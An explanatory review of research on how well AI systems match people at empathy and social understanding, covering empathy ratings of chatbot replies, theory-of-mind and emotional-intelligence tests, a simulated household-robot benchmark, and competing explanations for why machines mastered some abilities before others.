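Every comparison in the health review was in text, which leaves out most of what a good nurse does at a bedside, such as sitting down, leaning forward or staying silent. In the one study where patients heard the chatbot's answers aloud, the raters read a transcript. Howcroft and colleagues suggest testing voice systems in telephone appointments, which make up 26% of those with general practitioners in Britain. Until someone does, the results apply only to letters and messages, which are a growing part of medical practice but a small part of the social interaction Moravec had in mind.

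### When people know that a machine wrote it

Most of these raters did not know who had written each reply. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether it matters who people think wrote a reply, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed an AI was writing it and others believed another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic, with an effect size of 0.34. By the formula above, a reply labeled as human would be rated more empathic than one labeled as AI in about 60% of pairs.

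Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 participants, and found an effect of 0.47. The label had less effect on how well people felt understood than on how much they felt the writer shared their feelings and cared. Average ratings were above 8 out of 10 under either label, so knowing the source only slightly lowered people's opinion of a good reply.

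Even partial help from a machine can make a reply seem less empathic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,050 people medical advice and varied only the stated author. Advice attributed to an AI seemed less empathic than advice attributed to a human (an effect of 0.27), and the drop was almost as large for advice attributed to a human working with an AI (0.26). This complicates a proposal by Howcroft and colleagues that clinicians should write the answer and let a chatbot make the tone warmer, because patients who learned of the arrangement might credit the doctor with little more empathy than the machine.

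An honest service labels its AI replies as AI, so both effects apply at once. If they simply added up, an advantage of 0.54 minus a penalty of 0.34 would leave 0.20, and the AI would still win about 56% of pairs. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different people and questions. Festor and colleagues measured the combined effect more directly. They took relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4, chose the 50 texts from each that sounded most human, and varied the labels. The table compares the average ratings, out of 5, for the truthfully labelled texts in their first experiment.

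| Quality rated | Human text, labelled human | AI text, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Seems to detect the person's feelings | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Seems to have felt something similar | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Seems motivated to engage with empathy | 3.96 | 4.13 |

The machine still scores higher than people on everything except shared feeling. The label had no significant effect in this experiment, but the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants for not remembering which label they had seen. In a second experiment, the label appeared on every page beside a picture of a robot or a person, and the AI label lowered satisfaction (effect size 0.26) and the sense of shared feeling (0.21). The penalty may therefore depend on how much an application reminds users that they are talking to a machine.

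Ovsyannikova and colleagues also found that the AI kept its lead when readers knew the source. But PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which the human text overtook the AI's once readers learned who wrote each. Therapy may be different because people expect a therapist's concern to be real. Telling readers truthfully who wrote a text generally narrows the AI's lead and in some settings reverses it.

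### Choosing a person anyway

Ratings of a reply don't show whether people would choose to receive it, so Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between human and AI replies. In the first three experiments, participants read about an event, imagined themselves in it, and picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". They then rated the reply, which really did come from the source they picked. They did this for 16 or 20 rounds, with a new event each time. In the fourth experiment, participants described six events from their own lives and chose a source for each.

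| Experiment | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | about 0.8 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and selected writers | 62.1% | about 0.2 |
| 4 | Online participants, each answering one person | 58.4% | about 0.3 |

In all four experiments, people chose a human more often than the AI but rated the AI higher. The preference for humans was modest compared with the 50% that indifference would produce, and about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth experiments chose the AI most of the time. The true preference could be stronger, because someone with 20 free choices may try the option they like less out of curiosity. The ratings are also incomplete, because people who never chose the AI never rated it, and they may be the ones who would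 have liked it least.

In the first three experiments, participants read replies from both decks as they went along, and many kept returning to the source they rated lower, so the reason wasn't simply that they didn't know how good the AI's replies were. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people seeking emotional engagement consistently chose a human. Festor and colleagues note that many were willing to wait much longer for a human reply even though they could have had the AI's immediately.

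Outside a laboratory, though, people may have no one to turn to but a chatbot. Michael Inzlicht and his co-authors argued in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) that human empathy is genuine but takes effort. People tire of it and tend to avoid it, especially for strangers and members of other groups, whereas an AI can express it as well at the end of the day as at the start. Desmond Ong made a similar point to APS, noting that people can text an AI at two in the morning. Even when people would prefer a human, a hospital or helpline may not be able to provide one.

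### Empathy as a signal

One explanation for the preference is that people want more from empathy than comfort. Anat Perry, a co-author of Rubin's study, argued in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) that people also use it to predict how someone will treat them in future. When a friend gives up an evening to listen, that is evidence that she will do so again. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that the evidence weakens when empathy becomes "cheap, automated, or outsourced".

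Suppose, for illustration, that half of a widow's acquaintances would help her next month if she needed it. Writing a thoughtful letter takes an hour, so four in five of those who would help write one, but only one in ten of those who wouldn't. When a letter arrives, the chance that its sender would help is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Now suppose a chatbot can produce the same letter in ten seconds, and seven in ten of those who wouldn't help send one too. The chance falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, barely above the 50% she would have assumed without a letter, even though the letter is just as well written.

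This account explains why advice from a human with AI help loses almost as much as advice from an AI alone. It also explains why participants in Rubin and colleagues' study valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected AI had helped write it, although Zhao's smaller study could not confirm that finding. And it fits Zhao's result that the label matters more for caring than for understanding, since a person can understand someone without promising them anything.

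Other results fit less well. When Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply, participants credited the AI with more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person. Perceived effort was, however, more strongly linked to empathy when the writer was human. In the second experiment, each extra point of effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for a human reply and 0.59 for an AI reply. But these are correlations, and readers who liked a reply may well have assumed for that reason that it took more effort.

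General distrust of machines could also produce much of the penalty. In Reis and colleagues' study, the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of medical advice by 0.28, about as much as it lowered empathy. The signalling account doesn't explain that drop, because an adviser can give reliable advice without sacrificing anything. Wenger and colleagues accept that their participants may have been avoiding algorithms in general. Both explanations are probably partly right. The part of the penalty that comes from distrust should shrink as people get used to AI, while the part that comes from the missing commitment should last.

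What counts as mastery then depends on what the reply is for. If a written reply only has to comfort the reader as much as one from an ordinary paid worker would, machines had met that standard by 2024, with models that are now long out of date. Robots still could not clean a stranger's bathroom as well as an ordinary paid cleaner, which supports claim (a), that the popular expectation has failed. But if the reply has to give the recipient good reason to expect help next month, better wording can't achieve that. A developer could program a chatbot to ask the widow every Tuesday how she is getting on, and she might come to depend on it. But the chatbot would do the same for anyone, so its attention would not be evidence that she mattered to it.

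*Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in different relationships rather than by what the empathizer feels. Under that definition, a machine could master one function, such as calming a patient before an operation, but be unable to serve another. Moravec's landscape can't show this difference because it represents social interaction as a single peak.

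### Does anyone feel better afterwards?

High ratings would matter less if the replies did people no lasting good, and few studies have checked whether they do. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a 2025 clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot appeared to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. This is evidence that a chatbot can help, but not that it helps as much as a person would.

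In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three activities for two weeks. One group texted every day with another, randomly chosen first-year student. The second texted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be consistently supportive, using principles from relationship science. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

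Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot, Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also fell by about 2% among those who wrote in a journal. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, says in UBC's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the researchers had thought that the chatbot might do as well as the peer.

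The stranger had no training in comforting people, so the quality of the replies is unlikely to explain the result. A fellow student can also be lonely, need advice as well as give it, and meet the participant for lunch. Perry's account would predict this advantage, because two weeks of messages from a real student are evidence that a friendship is possible. But loneliness is the outcome on which a human partner should have the greatest advantage, and the participants were new students, not people in acute distress. The machine might do better in a trial that measured how well people slept after bad news, or whether they went back to their doctor.

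## Reading people: from written tests to live situations

Most of the machines' replies in these studies answered somebody who had already written down what was wrong. In company, people seldom do that. Suppose a dinner guest, Nora, asks her host how his brother likes his new job. The brother lost the job last week and is sitting across the table. To rescue the moment, the host needs several abilities at once:

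- Inferring beliefs: Nora thinks the brother still has the job.
- Recognizing emotion: the brother probably feels ashamed, not angry with Nora.
- Reading face and voice: he has stopped eating, and his "fine, thanks" comes out flat.
- Timing and turn-taking: the host has to speak before the silence grows awkward, but without cutting his brother off if he wants to answer.
- Keeping up a relationship: he should ring his brother tomorrow, and remember in a month to ask how the search is going.

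A written test can cover the first two quite well, because it can describe the scene in words. The other three need pictures, sound or time. Researchers divide the ability in similar ways. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists social perception, knowledge and memory, reasoning, theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and feel) and interaction. In the paper's April 2026 survey, 200 US adults readily credited AI agents with social intelligence, mostly because of how the agents behaved. But an agent with limited or brittle skills can still impress users, so their impressions don't show which of these abilities machines have.

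### Where will Sally look?

The standard test of whether someone can infer beliefs is the false-belief test. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested then has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

The answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. The test works because this answer differs from the object's real location. A young child who can't separate what Sally knows from what he knows will say the box. Children usually start to get it right at about four.

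In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then changed a few words in Kosinski's stories (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023). In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" as the end of the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

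| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Sam can't see inside and reads the label | 99% | Chocolate |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | Popcorn |
| Sam can't read | 98% | Popcorn |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | Popcorn |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | Popcorn |

The model seems to have learned how such stories usually end. In another of Ullman's versions, a man had just moved a cat from a basket to a box himself, yet the model gave a 99% probability that he thought the cat was still in the basket.

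Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the small problems, so nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplication. But the model's sensitivity to small changes in wording or formatting could also mislead its critics. Ullman later traced one of the failures he had first reported to a stray double space in his text. With a single space, the model leaned towards the right answer.

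### Current results on beliefs

Later models did much better on the standard stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reached human level on false-belief tests in 2024 and outscored people on understanding irony and other non-literal remarks. Rewording the stories has also become less of a problem. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models could not have seen them in training. They tested several 2025 models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it earned only seven points on those ten.

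Every model did badly on the other four questions, which depended on what a character could see. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. They tested only models on these stories, so some people might make the same mistake.

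Research on the inner workings of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, offers a possible reason for such mistakes. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that one set of components tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The first set is not specific to minds, since it also responds to a photograph taken before somebody moved the object, which is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief. Such a mechanism would work well for Sally but could give the wrong answer for Adu, whose belief is up to date as soon as he walks in. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs, but that doesn't affect the date of mastery, which depends only on whether the answers are right.

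*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies nested questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. This question is nominally fourth-order because it contains four beliefs, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, anyone who remembers that move can answer it. The paper therefore defines a question's effective order by taking each part of the chain in turn (Amy; Amy on Ben; Amy on Ben on Carol; and so on), finding the latest event that settles it, and counting the different events. In the cake example, one event settles every part, so the effective order is one. In a widely used older test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, so high scores on it are weak evidence of deep reasoning about minds.

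On new questions that really had the stated order, four leading models answering directly averaged 73.5% at first order and 20% at fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92% and 32.5%. Across all orders, people averaged 33% and GPT-6 Sol 56%, but the human figure comes from a small pilot with three stories that participants could not reread, so it doesn't show that the model is better than people who can. Much of the difficulty is bookkeeping, since GPT-6 Sol's fourth-order accuracy rose to 76% when it only had to record who had seen what and an ordinary program looked up the answers.

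Fourth-order beliefs rarely matter in everyday life. The first-order results matter more, because those questions are the same kind as Sally's. Three of the four models got more than a quarter of them wrong when the story had several moves and witnesses. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, also call models' reasoning about minds brittle, though they rely mostly on models that are now old. By 2026, the failures had shifted from reworded short stories to long stories and to scenes that a reader has to picture.

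### Emotional intelligence on paper

Models have a clearer lead on tests of emotional knowledge. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original trials. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

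Two of the tests involve identifying what somebody feels. In a question from the first, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models scored 78% on this test and people 60%. On the second, a harder test with longer stories about mixed feelings, the models scored 85% and people 67%. The other three tests involve deciding what to do about a feeling, either one's own or another person's. On one of these, where the test-taker chooses the most effective action in an upsetting situation, the models scored 78% and people 52%.

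The human scores came from students, university staff and online workers, so they only roughly represent the median adult. A bigger worry is that the right answers came from experts or psychological theories, and language models are trained on a great deal of expert writing and psychological theory. Some of the questions were also freely available online. Schlegel and colleagues partly addressed this by having ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which it could hardly have done well if it had only memorized the answers. The new versions were about as difficult for 467 human participants as the originals, and raters found 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original.

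But knowing the best response is only part of emotional intelligence. In another question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's meeting. The test-taker can choose the kindest option on the form without the risk of being late for a real meeting. The researchers also did not use the section of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test on recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues. The comparison therefore covers what people feel in described situations, but not cues such as the flat tone of the brother's "fine, thanks".

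Models can also judge how well people respond to others' feelings. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three experts, three language models and hundreds of paid lay people rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*.

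The researchers measured agreement using weighted kappa, because nobody can look up the true amount of empathy in a message. Kappa equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance), with each disagreement squared so that large ones count for more. If two raters' squared differences average 0.8 where chance would produce 2, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

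The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers compared the model with the middle rating of all three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's, so the higher kappa doesn't make the model better than an expert. The lay raters agreed with the experts less than the models did on all four rating schemes. Some of that may be lack of effort, since people who do small online tasks for pay tend not to read long instructions.

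The experts agreed well about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (0.77), but much less about whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29). Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that models used as judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". So models come close to expert level at recognizing the visible behaviours of a supportive conversation, but experts agree too little about whether a reply conveys understanding to provide much of a standard for judging models on it.

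### Seeing what another person sees

Results are worse outside text. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of a table with coloured blocks and a "director" on the far side. A partition hid the largest block from the director, but not from the model. If the director says to move the largest block, she must mean the largest one she can see.

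When asked which blocks the director could see, the models were right 71% of the time. When asked which block to move, they were right only 12% of the time, and 78% of the time they chose the block that the director couldn't see. Seven of the nine models got none of the twelve scenes right, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve. Adults make this mistake too. In published studies, their scores on the two kinds of question differ by about 44 percentage points, compared with 59 for the models. Several models improved when a prompt made them first list what the director could see, so they had the information but didn't use it until they were asked for it.

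The same nine models also described short animations in which two triangles coax, mock or trick each other. Most adults see intentions in these movements straight away. Judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The models averaged 2.3, compared with 4.3 for adults in an earlier study. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which were given sixteen still frames in a grid, while the adults watched a film. The judges were also different, since language models scored the models' descriptions and people scored the adults'.

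Machines do better at naming the emotion in a recording. Schlegel and colleagues cite a review that found automatic recognition from video, audio and text comparable to people's. But a recording with one agreed label is simpler than a face at dinner. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues argued in 2019 that the same facial movement can accompany different emotions, so an observer also needs the context. The brother's stiff face could mean shame or toothache, and the host can tell which because he knows about the job.

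### A week in a simulated household

The broadest test of social skill in context is LUDIUS, which researchers at LUDO Robotics and their colleagues released in November 2026. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes 750 episodes in which a model controls a household robot in a simulation. The episodes fall into six simulated weeks, three of which cover 15 social skills, from reading body language to keeping secrets. The model sees pictures from the robot's position, receives the residents' speech as text, and can search its memory of earlier days. It chooses what to say and do, and other language models play the residents.

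In one episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Her husband Arthur then asks the robot whether a friend is coming, and tells it to get the blue guest towel ready if so and put it away if not. Either action would answer his question. A tactful robot leaves the towel where it is, neither confirms nor denies the visit, and perhaps suggests that Arthur ask Margaret. GPT-6 Astra did this. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, moved the towel to the living-room table and wrote that the friend was coming, but did not say so aloud.

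| Model | Episodes passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% |
| Kimi K3 (best with public weights) | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% |

Kim and colleagues report no scores for people, so nobody can say whether 83.5% is above or below the median adult's score. They designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, and a considerate guest would probably pass most of them. The scores depend on the software around the model. With a bare interface, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of the episodes in the three main households. It passed almost 80% after the researchers added better tools, a searchable memory and clearer instructions.

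The differences between skills are more informative than the totals. Averaged over the best model from each of six developers, the pass rate was 87% for remembering people's preferences and habits, and 88% or 89% for understanding hints, sorting out ambiguous requests and changing course after a correction. It was only 66% for theory of mind. In about half of the leading models' failures on that skill, a resident did not know that somebody else had moved an object, and the robot did not tell them before they acted on their outdated belief. Sometimes the robot even confirmed the old location.

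This is the situation in the test about Sally and her marble, which models have passed in writing for years. The written test includes the question of where Sally will look, but a household robot has to notice without being asked that she is heading for the wrong place. The director task revealed the same weakness. Much of a person's social skill consists of noticing when there is such a question to answer.

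Another episode shows how such a lapse could do harm. Nadia felt shaky and dizzy and asked for something sweet while her daughter Claire was in her own room. Claude Fable 5.2 brought Nadia an apple and told her that Claire knew. But it had called Claire from where she couldn't hear, so Claire never came. Four other models in the comparison walked to Claire's room first.

### Timing and long acquaintance

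LUDIUS can test little of a conversation's timing. It checks whether the robot stops talking when somebody turns away and says goodbye, and whether it stays out of other people's conversations. But simulated time stops while the model computes its response, and the robot receives each remark only when the speaker has finished. In real conversation, Tanya Stivers and her colleagues found in 2009, speakers of ten languages left an average gap of about a fifth of a second between turns. Planning even a single word takes longer, so listeners have to predict when the speaker will finish and start preparing their answer before then.

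Machines can now reply fast enough for live conversation. In 2024 the French laboratory Kyutai released Moshi, a speech model that could listen while it talked and reply in about a fifth of a second. A quick reply can still come at the wrong moment, because a pause may mean that the speaker has finished or that she is trying not to cry. The 2026 tests described here used text or still images, so they provide no evidence that machines can tell these pauses apart as well as the median adult does.

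The evidence on relationships is just as thin. A LUDIUS week requires a robot to use on Thursday what it learned on Tuesday, and models are good at that. But before each episode the researchers give the model a history in which the robot did everything right, so it never has to win back the trust of someone whose secret it gave away. The test also covers only a week, and friendships last longer. In the two-week trial with first-year students, the supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a daily sentence in a journal did, which suggests that remembering what someone said is not enough to make a companion.

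### How far the social peak is under water

Claim (b) is that machines mastered social interaction before Moravec's other two peaks. By the standard of the median adult, they have roughly mastered its written parts. They can work out from a description what a person feels and what would help, and they can recognize a supportive reply. They also pass short false-belief stories, although most still make mistakes on long stories with many witnesses. Models took the emotional-intelligence tests around the start of 2025, when robots could not reliably manage an unfamiliar staircase or plug in a charger.

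It is unproven that machines match people at social interaction as a whole. Models are still worse than adults at seeing intention in movement, they often fail to act on what they know about others until somebody asks, and nobody has shown that they match people at timing or at keeping up a friendship. Machines have also partly mastered locomotion and hand-eye coordination, since robots can outrun people and fold towels, but in all three areas their success has been on well-defined tasks.

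There is a stronger case against Moravec's timetable for robots, which put household chores before any grasp of human psychology. A language model can now explain from a description of a family dinner why a brother went quiet, but no robot can be trusted to clear the table.

The simulator in LUDIUS handles balance and grip, so its results also suggest how models would perform if the physical problem were solved. Even with this help, the best model failed about one episode in six. In 47% of the leading models' failures, the robot set out to do the wrong thing. In the rest, it had the right aim but did not carry it out, for example because it wrote a reply and never spoke it.

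## Why some abilities came before others

By 2024 machines could write to a widow at least as comfortingly as an ordinary paid worker, but by late 2026 they still could not fold her laundry as well as a shop employee. Moravec's explanation, that physical skill is hard because it is old, covers the laundry better than the letter. Researchers have since proposed other explanations. His and three of theirs are easier to compare as rules that each predict an order:

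- The age rule: the longer natural selection has worked on an ability, the later machines master it.
- The data rule: the more examples of an ability people have already recorded, the sooner machines master it.
- The verifiability rule: the more cheaply and reliably someone can check an attempt, the sooner machines master the task.
- The error rule: the less a mistake costs, and the cheaper the equipment, the sooner machines master the task.

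### Age and computing power

In 1998, Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take 100 million million (10^14) instructions per second. He tested the figure on chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer about a thirtieth as powerful as his estimate for the brain. If Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two players should have been nearly equal, as they were. The test is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

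Erdil arrives at a similar figure by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion of them, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If each firing counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, about as many as one H100, a chip that AI companies buy by the thousand. A person reaches the age of 30 after roughly a billion seconds, so a human upbringing takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations.

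By the same arithmetic, the first year of life takes about 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the robot model π0.5 had used 6 × 10^22, within that range, and that the language model Grok 4 had used 5 × 10^26, at least fifty times as much as a human upbringing. Robot models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much computing as the largest models in other fields. The same laboratories often built both, so they could have used more computing for robots if it had helped. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of robot data and hardware limits held them back.

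Moravec was therefore roughly right about when the computing power would arrive, but robots did not become skilful when it did. Machine ability, which he pictured as water flooding a landscape of human abilities, has risen higher in some areas than in others.

### What evolution could have passed on

Erdil keeps the link with evolution but argues that evolution must have tuned the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. Storing the strength of every synapse would take about 100 terabytes, at one byte each. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Even at the full two bits per pair, or 750 megabytes, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the brain's connections.

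Moravec wrote in 1998 that an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but that a human brain is more like a block of marble that learning chisels into shape. This fits poorly with his 1988 claim that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. According to Erdil, people inherit mainly a very good method of learning to see and grasp.

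A genome too small to hold a whole brain could still hold some inherited skills, though, such as a rough program for walking. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much. The neural networks that control many walking robots have fewer than a million adjustable numbers, which at one byte each would fill less than 1% of Erdil's 400 megabytes.

Erdil also adds a condition to Moravec's rule. For the rule to apply, an ability must be old, and doing it better must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Otherwise natural selection would not have improved it, even over a long time.

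### Abilities on which people differ widely

Nobody can directly observe how strongly evolution selected for an ability, so Erdil proposes inferring it from how much people differ in that ability. Long, strong selection should leave people nearly equal. No healthy person's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the median, so they think chess is harder than controlling their muscles. Under Erdil's rule, however, a wider gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, means machines should master the task sooner.

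In December 2024 he used this reasoning, along with the supply of data, to forecast what AI would automate next. He listed the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and much of the remote work of senior managers. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. The forecast for mathematics was right within two years, but this doesn't show which explanation is correct, because all four rules would have put mathematical proofs ahead of plumbing.

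One reader of Erdil's essay objected that people also differ enormously in physical ability, as Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players show. Another replied that those sports are new, whereas running is old. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine hours, which is 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary person playing a chess champion would still lose with 4.5 times as much thinking time.

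The reply compares running times with chess results. If both are measured by who wins, an ordinary runner also loses to the champion every time, and the difference disappears. Until someone finds a common scale for such gaps, the rule can't rank abilities as different as running and chess. Erdil himself treats it as one signal among many.

### Was social skill under strong selection?

Social ability does not fit the age rule well. Susanne Shultz and her colleagues estimated in 2011 that primates began living in groups about 52 million years ago, and primates have had grasping hands for about as long. If age alone determined the order, machines would have learned to console people and to fold clothes at about the same time.

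Erdil answers that communication is old but faced little selection until human culture took off, because an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly. This is plausible for language, since the first good speaker would have had nobody to talk to. It is less convincing for empathy, because an ape that can tell an angry rival from a frightened one knows when to back away, even if the rival can't speak.

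Many scientists have thought that social life put primates under strong selection. Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mostly to deal with one another, and Robin Dunbar found in 1992 that species living in larger groups have a relatively larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and her colleagues found that diet predicted primates' brain size better than group size did. Their result concerns what made brains large, however, and selection can improve an ability without enlarging the brain.

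The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in the *2025 LLM Year in Review* that evolution optimized the human brain for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers optimize language models to imitate text, solve maths puzzles and win people's votes. He concluded that comparing the models with animals is misleading. If he is right, how long ago an ability evolved in animals is a poor guide to when machines will master it.

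The age rule misplaces either driving or writing a letter of condolence, however the age of a skill is counted. If the letter counts as a new skill because writing is only about 5,000 years old, then driving is newer still, and machines should have learned to drive first. If driving counts as old because it relies on sight, then the letter must also count as old, since it relies on understanding people.

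### What people had already recorded

Sight fits the age rule even less well. It is about as old as movement, yet machines became much better at recognizing objects around 2012, long before they could handle the objects they recognized. Narayanan points out that researchers had established most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, and then had to wait for graphics chips fast enough to use them. They also needed a large supply of pictures. The breakthrough came on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, which researchers could assemble only because people had been putting photographs on the internet for years.

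People had recorded even more text, including sympathy letters, advice columns and long exchanges between strangers on support forums. Language models could learn to write about grief from this text without anyone explaining it to them. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) treat language models as proof that a system can learn fluent language from an enormous amount of text, without any experience of what the words refer to.

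Robots had no supply of training data comparable to the text and images used to train large models. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view that material. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots need video matched with the commands that moved their motors, and the largest such collection made by people steering robots amounted to about one year of data. Goldberg calculated that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years.

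The rate did not hold, and Goldberg probably didn't expect it to. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that within three months the company Generalist AI had trained a model on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years. That shrank the gap from 100,000-fold to about 3,000-fold. Generalist AI also found that its larger models improved predictably with more data and computing, as language models had. A gap measured in years is only a rough guide, since an hour of video with motor commands contains different information from an hour of reading.

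Goldberg considers two ways to get more data without steering robots by hand: simulation and online video. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre in a simulated grip can make the difference between carrying a glass and dropping it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot recover the exact path of a finger from a flat picture. He therefore favours using conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, and saving the data they record while working. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Waymo learns from its robotaxis in the same way, which helps explain why driving came before housework.

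More recordings may not be enough if they leave out touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture them. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice listeners need. Nobody has built comparable technology for recording, transmitting and replaying touch. Yet Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people using their hands.

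To show what video leaves out, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. She still lit the match, so the experiment is better evidence that touch makes such tasks faster and easier than that they are impossible without it. She could also still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, which many robots cannot.

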